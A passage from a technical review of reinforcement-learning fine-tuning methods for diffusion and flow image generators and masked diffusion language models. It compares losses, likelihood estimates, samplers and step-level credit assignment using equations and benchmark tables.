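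$$v^+=(1-b)\,v_{\text{old}}+b\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+b)\,v_{\text{old}}-b\,v_\theta.$$

With $b=1$, $v^+$ is the new model's prediction and $v^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old prediction. The loss for an image with target velocity $v=\epsilon-x_0$ is

$$r\,\lVert v^+-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v^--v\rVert^2.$$

A good image pulls the new prediction towards that image's velocity. A bad image pulls the new prediction's reflection around the old prediction towards that image's velocity, which moves the new prediction the opposite way. Suppose one coordinate of the old prediction is 2, the image's velocity in that coordinate is 3, and $b=1$. The loss is then smallest at a new prediction of 3 if $r=1$, 1 if $r=0$, and 2 (no change) if $r=0.5$.

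Multiplying out the squares shows how close this is to AWM. Let $u=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$ be the change in the prediction and $d=v-v_{\text{old}}$ the old model's error. The loss becomes

$$b^2\lVert u\rVert^2-2b\,(2r-1)\,u\cdot d+\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The factor $2r-1$ ranges from −1 to 1 and acts as an advantage. At the start of a round, when $u=0$, the gradient points in the same direction as AWM's for that noisy image. The two losses differ once the model moves. For a bad image, the advantage-weighted part of AWM's loss keeps falling as the prediction moves further away. AWM limits this movement with a separate KL penalty, a squared distance from the predictions of a running average of recent models. In DiffusionNFT, the term $b^2\lVert u\rVert^2$ limits it within the loss itself by creating a minimum at a finite distance. "Likelihood-free" therefore describes how Zheng and colleagues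 derived and justified the loss more than any difference in computation.

Both methods separate training from sampling, so the trainer can generate images with any sampler, including fast ODE solvers whose steps have no usable probabilities, and needs to keep only the finished images. DiffusionNFT can also train on images from an older model without importance ratios, which let Zheng and colleagues sample from a slowly updated average of recent models. Sampling from the newest model gave quick early progress and then a collapse, while updating the average very slowly made training slow.

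In direct comparisons on four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Its GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO used guidance and still needed more than 5,000 iterations to reach 0.95. ODE samplers also gave better results than SDE samplers. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to image quality, which matters because the generated images are also the training data.

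In one of their ablations, removing the term for bad images made the rewards collapse almost immediately. This fits the suspicion that RWR lost to DDPO in the 2023 comparison partly because it had no way to push the model away from bad images, and not only because it treated the image as one action.

### Varying the loss, the likelihood and the sampler separately

AWM and DiffusionNFT changed several things at once. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these changes. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the only reward and varied three choices.

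The first choice was which loss to use: EPG, PEPG, PAR or GRPO. EPG is a plain policy gradient that uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, without clipping or dividing by the standard deviation. PEPG adds a penalty for moving away from the model that generated the samples, and PAR uses regression to fit the log of the importance ratio to the advantage. All except GRPO provably share the same optimum.

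DDPO estimates an image's log-probability with the path estimate, which adds up the log-probabilities of the steps the sampler took. AWM uses the ELBO estimate, which adds fresh noise to the finished image and measures the network's squared error.

The last choice was between an SDE sampler with 40 steps and an ODE sampler with 10. The path estimate needs the probability of each step, so it works only with the SDE sampler.

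The table gives the GenEval scores along with four measures that training did not target: two models of human preference (PickScore and HPSv2.1), a predictor of beauty ratings, and ImageReward, which also reflects how well the image fits the prompt.

| Loss | Likelihood | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Path | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.240 | 4.55 | 0.83 |
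| EPG | Path | SDE with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 0.263 | 5.12 | 1.15 |
| EPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.252 | 5.03 | 0.75 |
| EPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 | 0.281 | 5.33 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.96 | 23.25 | 0.302 | 5.47 | 1.35 |
| PEPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 | 0.289 | 5.33 | 1.26 |
| PAR | ELBO | SDE | 0.94 | 22.79 | 0.281 | 5.26 | 1.16 |
| PAR | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 | 0.300 | 5.42 | 1.35 |
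| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 | 0.272 | 5.10 | 1.03 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate is the dominant factor and that the loss matters little. The final scores only partly support this. The cleanest test of the estimate is EPG with an SDE sampler and no guidance, where switching from the path estimate to the ELBO lowered GenEval from 0.92 to 0.90 but improved three of the four other measures. With guidance, the path estimate reached a GenEval score of 0.95, nearly the same as the best ELBO runs.

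The loss makes little difference in the ODE rows, where GenEval stays between 0.94 and 0.96. In the ELBO rows with an SDE sampler, GenEval ranges from 0.90 to 0.96, but those runs differ in more than the loss, since the PEPG run made two updates per round of sampling and the other two made one.

The advantage on the other measures is also smaller than it looks in the table. Choi and colleagues repeated two of the ELBO and ODE runs three times. In those repeats, PEPG averaged 22.55 on PickScore (standard deviation 0.35) and 0.269 on HPSv2.1 (standard deviation 0.018). The single path run with guidance scored 22.48 and 0.263, both well within one standard deviation of those averages. The ELBO still has the higher aesthetic score, at 5.35 against 5.12.

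### Where the savings come from

The methods differ much more in compute than in score. PEPG with the ELBO and the ODE sampler reached 0.95 on GenEval in about 90 GPU hours, PAR in about 102, and Flow-GRPO in 423. EPG with the path estimate is listed at 750 hours, but the same table gives that run's score as 0.93, so it may never have reached 0.95. DiffusionNFT, which also trains on finished images, took about twice as long as PEPG.

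Much of this saving comes from the sampler. With the ELBO and a 40-step SDE sampler, training was 1.24 times as fast as with Flow-GRPO. Switching to a 10-step ODE sampler raised this to 4.68 times. That further 3.8-fold speedup is close to the fourfold drop in steps, and the two samplers needed similar numbers of prompts.

The ELBO still directly accounts for some of the speedup. The SDE version was slightly faster than Flow-GRPO even though it took four times as many steps per image, or twice as many network evaluations once Flow-GRPO's guidance is counted, so it must have learned from fewer images. The one-step framing therefore saves compute in two ways: each image gives a more useful update, and generating it takes less compute because training no longer requires the step probabilities.

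Choi and colleagues attribute the first saving to the quality of the likelihood estimate, but their own ablation counts against this. They compared three ways of weighting the squared error at different noise levels. Only $(1-t)/t$, the weight that makes the result a true bound on the log-probability, failed to train stably. Equal weights worked, and so did an adaptive rule that divides by the size of the current error. The other two teams saw the same pattern. Xue and colleagues preferred $w(t)=t$ to the true bound, and DiffusionNFT collapsed with $w(t)=1-t$, which also favors nearly clean images. These methods do better when they move away from the correct likelihood, so they probably don't succeed by estimating it well. The low-noise target from AWM's analysis is a more plausible reason.

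### Different scores for the same method

AWM scored 0.985 on GenEval in its own paper but only 0.89 in tests by Choi and colleagues. Its text-rendering score was also lower in their tests, at 0.80 compared with 0.96. DiffusionNFT scored 0.98 on GenEval in its own paper and 0.95 in their tests. AWM's GenEval gap of almost 0.1 is larger than any difference between the rows of the table above.

The training settings suggest some likely causes. Choi and colleagues gave AWM 200 updates on GenEval, compared with 720 for their own method, though each AWM round used more prompts. They used an ODE sampler for AWM, whereas Xue and colleagues used one that adds some noise. They also trained AWM and DiffusionNFT without guidance but turned it on when measuring GenEval. Their own method had the same mismatch and still scored 0.96, so the mismatch can't fully explain AWM's result. The published settings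 don't show which cause matters most.

The study is therefore a poor basis for ranking AWM, DiffusionNFT and PEPG. The case for training on finished images is stronger, because three teams with different losses all found that it took several times less compute than Flow-GRPO. But all three used the same base model and similar rewards in their main tests, and the size of the speedup depends heavily on how well each team set up its baseline.

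### When the bound moves away from the likelihood

The chain still has one theoretical advantage, which is that its step probabilities are exact however far training has moved the model. *Diffusion Policy Optimization without Drifting Apart* sets out the risk of giving this up. The ELBO equals the true log-probability minus a gap $D_\theta$ that is never negative, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{ELBO}=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)-\nabla_\theta D_\theta.$$

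The gap between an image's log-likelihood and its ELBO measures how far the learned denoising is from the true reversal of the noising process. In a well-pretrained model, this gap is close to its minimum, so its gradient is close to zero and the ELBO's gradient approximates that of the log-likelihood. RL can move the model out of this region. The risk is greatest for images with negative advantages, where training can lower the ELBO by widening the gap, which makes the model worse at denoising without making those images less likely.

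The proposed remedy is to add a term to every update that raises the ELBO of all the model's own samples, good and bad, which closes the gap again. The paper reports steadier training and higher rewards with this term, but on text and simulated control tasks rather than images. The term $b^2\lVert u\rVert^2$ in DiffusionNFT and the KL penalty in AWM probably steady training in a similar way, since they keep the new predictions close to those of earlier models. Image runs of several hundred updates reached high scores without the added ELBO term, so the drift can't have been severe at that length, but none of the three image studies measured the gap directly.

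## Where do chance and credit enter in a flow model?

The multi-step framing provides exact step probabilities only if each denoising step is random. A flow model's usual ODE sampler is deterministic after the starting noise is drawn, so each step has only one possible action.

This leaves the importance ratio undefined. Suppose the old model moves one coordinate of a sample from 1.00 to 0.80, and the updated model would move it to 0.79. Each model's step is impossible under the other.

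*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Dr. GRPO's) gives two reasons to avoid deterministic steps. The first is that calculating probabilities takes a lot of computation, because it involves the divergence of the velocity field. But that calculation gives the likelihood of a finished image, and a single deterministic step has no density to compute. The second reason, that RL requires varied attempts, is stronger.

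### A random sampler with the same output distribution

Flow-GRPO trains with an SDE sampler instead. Time $t$ again runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). Let $\hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ be the network's estimate of the noise in the current sample, $z$ fresh standard normal noise, and $h$ the step size. One step is then

$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\,v_\theta-\frac{h\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z.$$

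The first two terms are the ordinary ODE step. The last term adds fresh noise, and the third removes some of the old noise to compensate. The next state now follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_t^2h$, so its log-probability is a squared error, as in DDPO, and the ratio is easy to compute. With $a=0.7$, the noise level $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ is 2.1 at $t=0.9$, 0.7 at $t=0.5$ and 0.23 at $t=0.1$, so early steps are much more random than late ones.

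The compensation preserves the distribution of samples. Fresh noise spreads out the density $p_t$ at a rate of $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla^2p_t$. The third term moves samples towards denser regions at a speed of $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$, which changes the density at a rate of

$$-\nabla\cdot\big(p_t\,\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t\big)=-\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla^2p_t,$$

because $p_t\nabla\log p_t=\nabla p_t$. The two effects cancel, leaving only the effect of the velocity. No extra network is necessary, since the score $\nabla\log p_t$ equals $-\hat\epsilon/t$. At every moment, the two samplers therefore produce the same distribution, although the same starting noise leads them to different images.

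The score formula assumes that the network's velocity is the correct one for the distribution it generates. Pretraining makes this approximately true, but an update that raises the reward doesn't enforce it. After fine-tuning, the ODE and SDE samplers may therefore produce somewhat different distributions even with very small steps.

### What finite steps disturb

The cancellation is exact only for infinitely small steps. If the noise estimate is accurate, a step of size $h$ should leave noise with variance $(t-h)^2$, but Flow-GRPO's update exceeds this by

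$$\frac{\sigma_t^2h^2}{t}+\frac{\sigma_t^4h^2}{4t^2}.$$

At $t=0.5$, a sampler with 10 equal steps leaves a variance of 0.172 instead of 0.160, an excess of about 8%. With 40 steps, the excess is about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues saw the difference in their images, where samples from 40 SDE steps looked the same as ODE samples, but with 10 or 5 steps the colors drifted and fine details blurred.

They nevertheless trained with 10 sampling steps and tested with 40. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward, probably because GRPO compares images only with others from the same flawed sampler. Cutting to 5 steps gave no consistent further gain.

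Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, were less tolerant of the leftover noise, because reward models learn from clean images. Their alternative sampler rebuilds each state from the network's estimates of the clean image $\hat x_0$ and the noise:

$$x_{t-h}=(1-t+h)\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{(t-h)^2-s_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon+s_t\,z.$$

The squares of the two noise coefficients add up to $(t-h)^2$ for any value of $s_t$. With this sampler, images looked cleaner, and both Flow-GRPO and the paper's own method improved substantially. However, the paper's analysis exaggerates the original problem because it gives Flow-GRPO's compensating term the wrong sign, which makes the excess variance in the 10-step example about seven times too large. The experiments started from the Flow-GRPO code, so the error probably didn't affect the results.

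### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 24 images per prompt and three separate rewards. The table also shows DeQA, a model's rating of image quality on a separate set of prompts. The DeQA score was 4.07 before training.

| Reward | Before | After, with KL penalty | After, without | DeQA with | DeQA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
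| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

The largest GenEval gain was in placing objects relative to each other, where accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99. Without the KL penalty, training on PickScore preserved image quality but lost most of the variety, so different starting noises gave nearly the same picture.

The GenEval training prompts came from the benchmark's own templates, so the tests of generalization are more informative than the headline score. After training on 60 kinds of object, the model scored 0.90 on 20 unseen kinds, up from 0.64. After training on groups of two to four objects, it drew five or six with an accuracy of 0.48, up from 0.13. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, its score for two-dimensional layout rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its score for texture fell from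 0.734 to 0.724.

The amount of randomness mattered too. With $a=0.1$, the images in a group varied too little and the reward rose slowly. Learning sped up as $a$ increased to 0.7 and was no faster at 1.0. Even larger values damaged the images so badly that the reward fell to zero.

### Random steps in a window

Flow-GRPO makes the whole path random. According to *Dynamic-TreeRPO* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), MixGRPO uses SDE steps only inside a window and ODE steps elsewhere, and trains only the steps in the window. The window slides from the noisy end of the path towards the clean end during training.

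Limiting randomness to a few steps narrows exploration but makes credit easier to assign. If a group of images shares its starting noise and only the third and fourth steps are random, any difference in reward originates in those two steps. An early window can change how many objects appear, while a late one can change little besides texture. The parameters also influence the ODE steps, but those steps have no log-probability, so the policy gradient omits their effect on the reward. Moving the window makes each step random in turn, so that each can contribute to the gradient.

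*Neighbor GRPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2025) directly compares MixGRPO and DanceGRPO by using each to train FLUX on the preference model HPSv2.1. MixGRPO, which makes only a window of steps random, scored 0.371, compared with 0.356 for DanceGRPO, which makes every step random. The two scored nearly the same on three measures that training did not target. In this one comparison, then, the window seems to improve the target reward with little loss on the other measures.

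Dynamic-TreeRPO places a branching tree inside the window. All images for a prompt share one path up to the window, which saves computation, and the path then splits in two at successive steps. The noise grows with each level of the tree so that the branches differ more. But the paper's equation for this sampler raises the noise without raising the compensating term, so the sampler no longer preserves the original distribution. Fu and colleagues report nearly 50% better training efficiency, but their full method also adds a supervised loss and a new clipping rule, so the gain can't be attributed to the tree alone.

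### Random starting points only

Neighbor GRPO removes the SDE altogether. It draws one base noise $\epsilon^*$ and makes a group of similar starting points from it:

$$\epsilon_i=\sqrt{1-s^2}\,\epsilon^*+s\,\delta_i,$$

where each $\delta_i$ is fresh standard normal noise. Every $\epsilon_i$ is still standard normal, and any two have a correlation of $1-s^2$, or 0.91 when $s=0.3$. An ODE sampler turns each starting point into an image.

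Training still needs probabilities, so He and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem) invented some. At a given step they choose one path in the group as the anchor and recompute its next state $x_\theta$ with the current network. They then assign each path $i$ the probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_\theta\rVert^2)}{\sum_k\exp(-\lVert x_k-x_\theta\rVert^2)}.$$

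Raising $\pi_i$ pulls the anchor towards path $i$. At the first update on a batch, all ratios are 1 and the advantages sum to zero, so the gradient pushes $x_\theta$ in the direction $\sum_iA_ix_i$, towards the better paths and away from the worse ones. The form of $\pi_i$ starts to matter only once the model has moved.

He and colleagues present this as a rigorous form of policy-gradient training, but the sampler never draws from $\pi_i$, so the usual proof that policy gradients are unbiased doesn't apply. The method is better understood as comparing neighboring paths to estimate which way to move. It can explore only the images that the ODE already produces from nearby starting points. Because the paths differ before the first step, comparing them also can't show which step improved the image.

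With an efficient 8-step ODE solver, the method took 45 seconds per iteration, compared with 238 seconds for both DanceGRPO and MixGRPO with 25 steps. Its HPSv2.1 score was 0.366, equal to MixGRPO's and slightly below DanceGRPO's 0.371. It scored higher than both on UnifiedReward, a preference model that was not part of the training reward. In a study with 46 people, its images won 72% of comparisons against DanceGRPO and 61% against MixGRPO.

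Most of the saving came from training on fewer states. A whole group can share one anchor, so the 8-step version needed 1.33 training passes per image, while the baselines needed 14. A 25-step version with four passes took 142 seconds per iteration, slightly longer than a fast 8-step version of MixGRPO that also used four passes.

The HPSv2.1 score also depended on how close together the starting points were. It was 0.375 at $s=0.3$ and 0.379 at $s=0.5$, but only 0.364 with independent starting points ($s=1$). At $s=0.1$ it was 0.357, probably because the images were too similar to compare usefully.

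### One advantage for every step

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage. As with text tokens, this gives the correct expected gradient but adds noise.

The noise matters more if the steps do different jobs. Savani and colleagues explain the division of labor through spatial frequency, the fineness of a pattern in the image. Natural images have most of their energy in coarse patterns, while random noise is equally strong at every frequency. The ratio of signal to noise at frequency $k$ is therefore

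$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k)=\left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2\frac{1}{k^\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=2$, a typical value for photographs, a pattern at $k=1$ matches the noise in strength at $t=0.5$, while a pattern ten times finer does so only at $t\approx0.09$. Early steps therefore determine the layout, and late steps fill in edges and textures.

Equal advantages also don't produce equal gradients, because the gradient of a step's log-probability with respect to the predicted velocity is proportional to $\sqrt h/\sigma_t$. With Flow-GRPO's schedule, this gradient is typically nine times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$, so the steps that least affect the final sample get the largest gradients. A related method, TempFlow-GRPO, multiplies each advantage by a weight proportional to $\sigma_t\sqrt h$, which cancels this imbalance when the steps are of equal size.

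### Crediting each step with its own improvement

Savani and colleagues' method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, estimates how good an unfinished image will turn out to be. From each state on the path, five quick ODE steps produce a preview of the finished image, and the reward model scores it. If $r_t$ is the preview's reward with $t$ steps left, then the step that follows earns the gain

$$g_t=r_{t-1}-r_t.$$

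All the images in a group start from the same noise, so they also share the first preview. The method normalizes each gain by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed over all images and steps. Normalizing each step separately would make the small late gains count as much as the large early ones. In an ablation, that version learned more slowly but reached a similar final reward.

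Like the bonuses in potential-based shaping, the gains telescope. They add up to the final reward minus the reward of the shared first preview, so using them as step rewards would leave the objective unchanged. But the method credits each step only with its own gain, not with the later gains it makes possible. This is PPO's $\lambda=0$ setting, and it gives the correct expected gradient if the preview's reward equals the true expected reward from that state.

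A single ODE preview doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one first step leads to images with an average reward of 0.6 but its preview scores 0.4, while for another step both numbers are 0.5. The gains favor the second step, although the first is better. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar previews and treats each as an average over the possible random completions, on the grounds that ODE and SDE samplers have matching distributions. But those distributions match across all starting noises, not across the completions of one unfinished image.

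The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 10 denoising steps. The method learned faster per iteration than Flow-GRPO in all four combinations of reward and prompts, and reached a higher final reward in three. The previews slow generation, which took 1.8 times as long as Flow-GRPO's with PickScore as the reward and 3.8 times as long with ImageReward. Savani and colleagues still report 20 to 40% less total time, because the method needed a third to a half as many iterations.

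Improvements on other measures were smaller. After training on PickScore without classifier-free guidance, both methods scored 0.60 on GenEval. With guidance, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68. In a longer run with GenEval as the reward, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reached 0.87 after 400 GPU hours. Savani and colleagues compare this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, but that baseline looks too low, since Choi and colleagues measured 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after 423 GPU hours.

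Flow-GRPO also diverged in two of their settings, one with UnifiedReward and one with a mixture of text accuracy and PickScore, while the stepwise method stayed stable. Liu and colleagues had trained Flow-GRPO on text accuracy without divergence, so the instability may depend on the setup.

### Variants that made no difference

Savani and colleagues also tried three changes to the gains, and none significantly improved on the simple version.

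The first method subtracted a running average of past gains at each step, which should have reduced noise. The second credited each step with later gains, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The third avoided the SDE by training each prediction to agree with a later one, weighted by the gains, but it was far less stable.

Adding discounted later gains to each step's credit worked about as well as crediting each step only with its own gain. Without the discount, adding later gains would give the unbiased $\lambda=1$ setting with the preview as a baseline, and over 10 steps the discounted version is fairly close to that. The bias from using only each step's own gain was therefore probably small here. The result also suggests that part of the advantage over Flow-GRPO comes from having a good baseline for each state rather than from isolating each step's effect.

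Runs with two, five and eight ODE steps per preview also performed similarly in the supplement, although previews with three or fewer steps are too noisy according to the main text.

### Other ways to divide the credit

Tong and colleagues start from the same gains but treat some steps as turning points. At a turning point, the preview rewards reverse direction and begin to move the same way as the overall change from start to finish. They credit such a step with the entire change from its own preview to the final reward.

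*Step-level Reward for Free in RL-based T2I Diffusion Model Fine-tuning* (Liao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoCA, a method that divides the final reward among the steps without using previews. CoCA measures how similar each intermediate state is to the finished image and gives each step a share of the reward in proportion to the increase in similarity.

AdaScope, the method in *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), uses the final reward for every step it trains but skips some steps. On each path, it starts training once the match between prompt and predicted image has stabilized and stops once the reward has leveled off.

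The table applies these rules to one path of four steps. The path's preview rewards are 0.5 at the start and then 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the group's average final reward is 0.6. The similarity shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and AdaScope has selected the middle two steps. None of the values have been divided by a standard deviation.

| Signal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
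| Same advantage for all (Flow-GRPO) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gains (Stepwise-Flow-GRPO) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gains with turning points | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Similarity shares (CoCA) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Selected steps (AdaScope) | none | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

With turning points, the gains no longer telescope to the total improvement. The plain gains add up to 0.3, the true improvement from start to finish. With the second step as a turning point, they add up to 0.6, because the later gains count twice. Maximizing this total is a different objective, which favors paths that dip and recover over equally good paths that don't. Crediting every step with the change up to the final reward would be unbiased, but this method decides which steps qualify only after seeing how the path ended.

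The measured benefit is modest on two of the three tasks. Compared with their own rerun of Flow-GRPO, Tong and colleagues' method raised GenEval from 0.967 to at most 0.973 and text accuracy from 0.958 to at most 0.972. PickScore rose from 24.02 to 24.73. Without a KL penalty, their method took only about 700 steps to match the PickScore that Flow-GRPO had at step 2,300. These comparisons change the gains and the turning points together, so they don't show how much the turning points contribute.

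CoCA's shares add up to the final advantage, so the objective stays the same. However, Liao and colleagues' proof of this is flawed. It relies on potential-based shaping, which requires a potential that depends only on the current state, but theirs also depends on the finished image. Their gradient formula is wrong for the same reason, because it ignores the shares of earlier steps even though later steps can change them. Similarity also measures only how far a step moved towards the finished image, not whether that was a good direction, so the harmful first step in the table gets the largest reward.

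Even so, CoCA performed well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model. On unseen prompts, its images had a predicted beauty rating of 7.41, compared with 6.83 for DDPO, and it needed 1.25 to 2 times fewer samples than the next-best method. When Liao and colleagues instead scored intermediate predictions with the reward model, the rating on training prompts was 6.68, below DDPO's 7.11. This seems to contradict Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. Liao and colleagues attribute the low rating to the poor quality of the intermediate images, and the five-step previews of a newer flow model are probably much easier to score.

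AdaScope leaves the reward unchanged and adds no step rewards that could telescope, but dropping steps removes terms from the reward's gradient. Because all steps share one network, the remaining terms need not point in the best direction for the whole path. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding AdaScope to DDPO still cut the time per batch from 4.55 to 2.65 minutes and the time to reach a PickScore of 22 from 13.2 to 5.4 hours. On average, it trained on steps from about 5 to 32.

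AdaScope therefore skips the earliest steps, where Savani and colleagues found the largest gains. Both choices can make sense. The first steps strongly affect the image, but so much happens after them that the final reward is a noisy measure of their quality. A method with previews can train them directly, while a method with only the final reward may do better not to train them. The evidence on late steps is more consistent. When Tong and colleagues made only the first eight of ten steps random, training was faster and the results improved, but performance dropped sharply when only the first four were random.

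## What are the actions when text is filled in out of order?

A masked diffusion language model doesn't need the added noise of an SDE sampler, because it already draws its tokens at random. But each step also requires choosing which masked positions to fill. Samplers often do this by a fixed rule, and researchers disagree about whether to treat the choice as part of the policy.

### One text, many paths

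At each step, the sampler keeps some of the network's predicted tokens and blanks the rest again. For LLaDA and Dream, the open models used in most of the experiments below, the sampler usually keeps the tokens predicted with the highest confidence.

Suppose a prompt asks for three matching colors, and a well-trained model answers "red red red" or "blue blue blue" equally often. When all three positions are blank, the model gives red a probability of 0.5 at each. If the sampler keeps one "red" and blanks the rest, the next pass gives red a probability of 1 at the other two positions. If it instead keeps all three tokens from the first pass, the colors match only a quarter of the time, because each token was sampled independently.

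The sampler can reach "red red red" in six orders if it fills one blank per step, and by 13 paths if it can fill several at once. With one blank per step and a random order, the text's probability is the average of six products, one for each order. Here every product is 0.5 × 1 × 1. A real network's predictions aren't consistent across orders, so the products differ, and computing the average requires predictions for all seven versions of the text that have at least one blank. A text of 256 tokens has $2^{256}-1$ such versions.

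There is no ready left-to-right likelihood either. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a token decoder predicts each token only from those before it, so one pass over a finished reply gives the probability of every token. A masked diffusion network uses context from both directions, and one pass covers only one pattern of blanks. Left-to-right probabilities would take one pass per token to compute and would describe an order that the sampler didn't use.

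### Tokens as actions

An early RL method called d1 uses the single-pass approximation, a mean-field estimate that predicts every token from a blank reply. This estimate gives "red red red" a probability of 0.125 instead of 0.5, and the impossible "red red blue" the same 0.125. d1 also trains the network only on blank replies, although the sampler fills most positions when other tokens are already visible.

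According to *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, two later methods, UniGRPO and coupled-GRPO, use each token's share of the ELBO instead. For a reply $y$ of $L$ tokens, the ELBO is

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{L}{\ell}\sum_{i\ \text{blank}}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid \text{visible tokens})\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is a random number of blanks from 1 to $L$, placed at random. This equals the average log-probability of the tokens over all orders that fill one blank at a time. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the ELBO is a lower bound for a sampler with a random order. In the color example all orders are equally probable, and the bound is exact at log 0.5.

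Only the whole sum has this meaning. In the example, each token's share is a third of log 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79, but no choice during generation has that probability. When the three tokens are generated from left to right, their probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 1.

### The whole text as one action

ELBO-based Sequence-level Policy Optimization (ESPO), proposed in the same paper, treats the finished text as a single action and uses the full ELBO as the text's log-probability. It divides the log of the importance ratio by the text's length, as GSPO does, because training was unusable without it.

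A two-by-two experiment on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles varied the action and the likelihood estimate separately:

| | Mean-field estimate | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| Each token is an action | Failed to learn effectively | Learned at first, then became unstable and collapsed |
| The whole text is one action | Failed to learn effectively | Learned quickly and steadily, with the highest reward |

The estimate therefore determined whether the model learned at all, and the choice of action mattered only once the estimate was good enough. The paper attributes the collapse to splitting a bound that is valid only as a whole. The formulas suggest a more specific cause. Let $d_k$ be the change in token $k$'s share of the ELBO since sampling. The token version averages $e^{d_k}$, while the text version exponentiates the average of $d_k$. At the first update on a batch, every $d_k$ is zero, so the two gradients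 are identical. They differ only in later updates, and ESPO makes eight updates per batch.

Noise in the shares then does more damage in the token version. Suppose a random mask blanks 8 of 256 positions, so each blank has a weight of 32, and the log-probability at each blank has risen by 0.1. Each blanked token then gets a ratio of $e^{3.2}$, or about 25, while the whole text gets a ratio of 1.11. UniGRPO leaves out the weight that causes this problem, so the collapse doesn't show that every token-level use of the ELBO must fail.

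A second experiment compared three estimates of the KL penalty. If $d$ is the text's log-probability under the current model minus that under the reference model, they are

$$k_1=d,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12d^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-d}-1+d.$$

Differentiating $k_1$ directly gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it doesn't keep the model close to the reference model. Training with $k_1$ improved the model at first, but then performance collapsed. The estimate $k_3$, common in token-level training, can become extremely large when computed over whole texts. At $d=-10$ it is about 22,000, while $k_2$ is 50. Training with $k_3$ stagnated at a low reward, and only $k_2$ worked well. The choice of estimator doesn't explain ESPO's lead over d1, because switching d1 to $k_2$ only raised its average Sudoku score from 22.2% to 22.7%.

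The table gives ESPO's accuracy with LLaDA, averaged over replies of up to 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The method wd1 weights log-probabilities by reward without using importance ratios.

| Accuracy (%) | Untuned | d1 | wd1 | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 18.7 | 33.9 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 37.0 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 39.5 |

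The gains are large on the two puzzle tasks and modest in mathematics. ESPO's developers argue that puzzles require consistency across the whole answer, which a whole-text objective rewards. Scores also depend heavily on the reply format. Untuned Dream solved 8.5% of the Sudoku puzzles when it could write out its reasoning, but 98.1% with a different prompt and a limit of 24 tokens. Some of the improvement on Sudoku may therefore come from learning to use the long format rather than to solve the puzzles.

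### The path as actions

In the multi-step framing, each partly blank text is a state. Kunde and colleagues derive an exact policy gradient for this framing, in which the log-probability of a step is the sum of one term for the positions the sampler filled and another for the tokens it wrote there. The position term has no gradient only if the choice of positions doesn't depend on the model. Their method drops this term even though their sampler first fills the positions where the model is most confident, so the gradient they implement isn't exact.

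*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* keeps both parts. Each action has two stages: the model proposes a token for every blank, then selects which proposals to keep. With $R$ as the final reward, the gradient is

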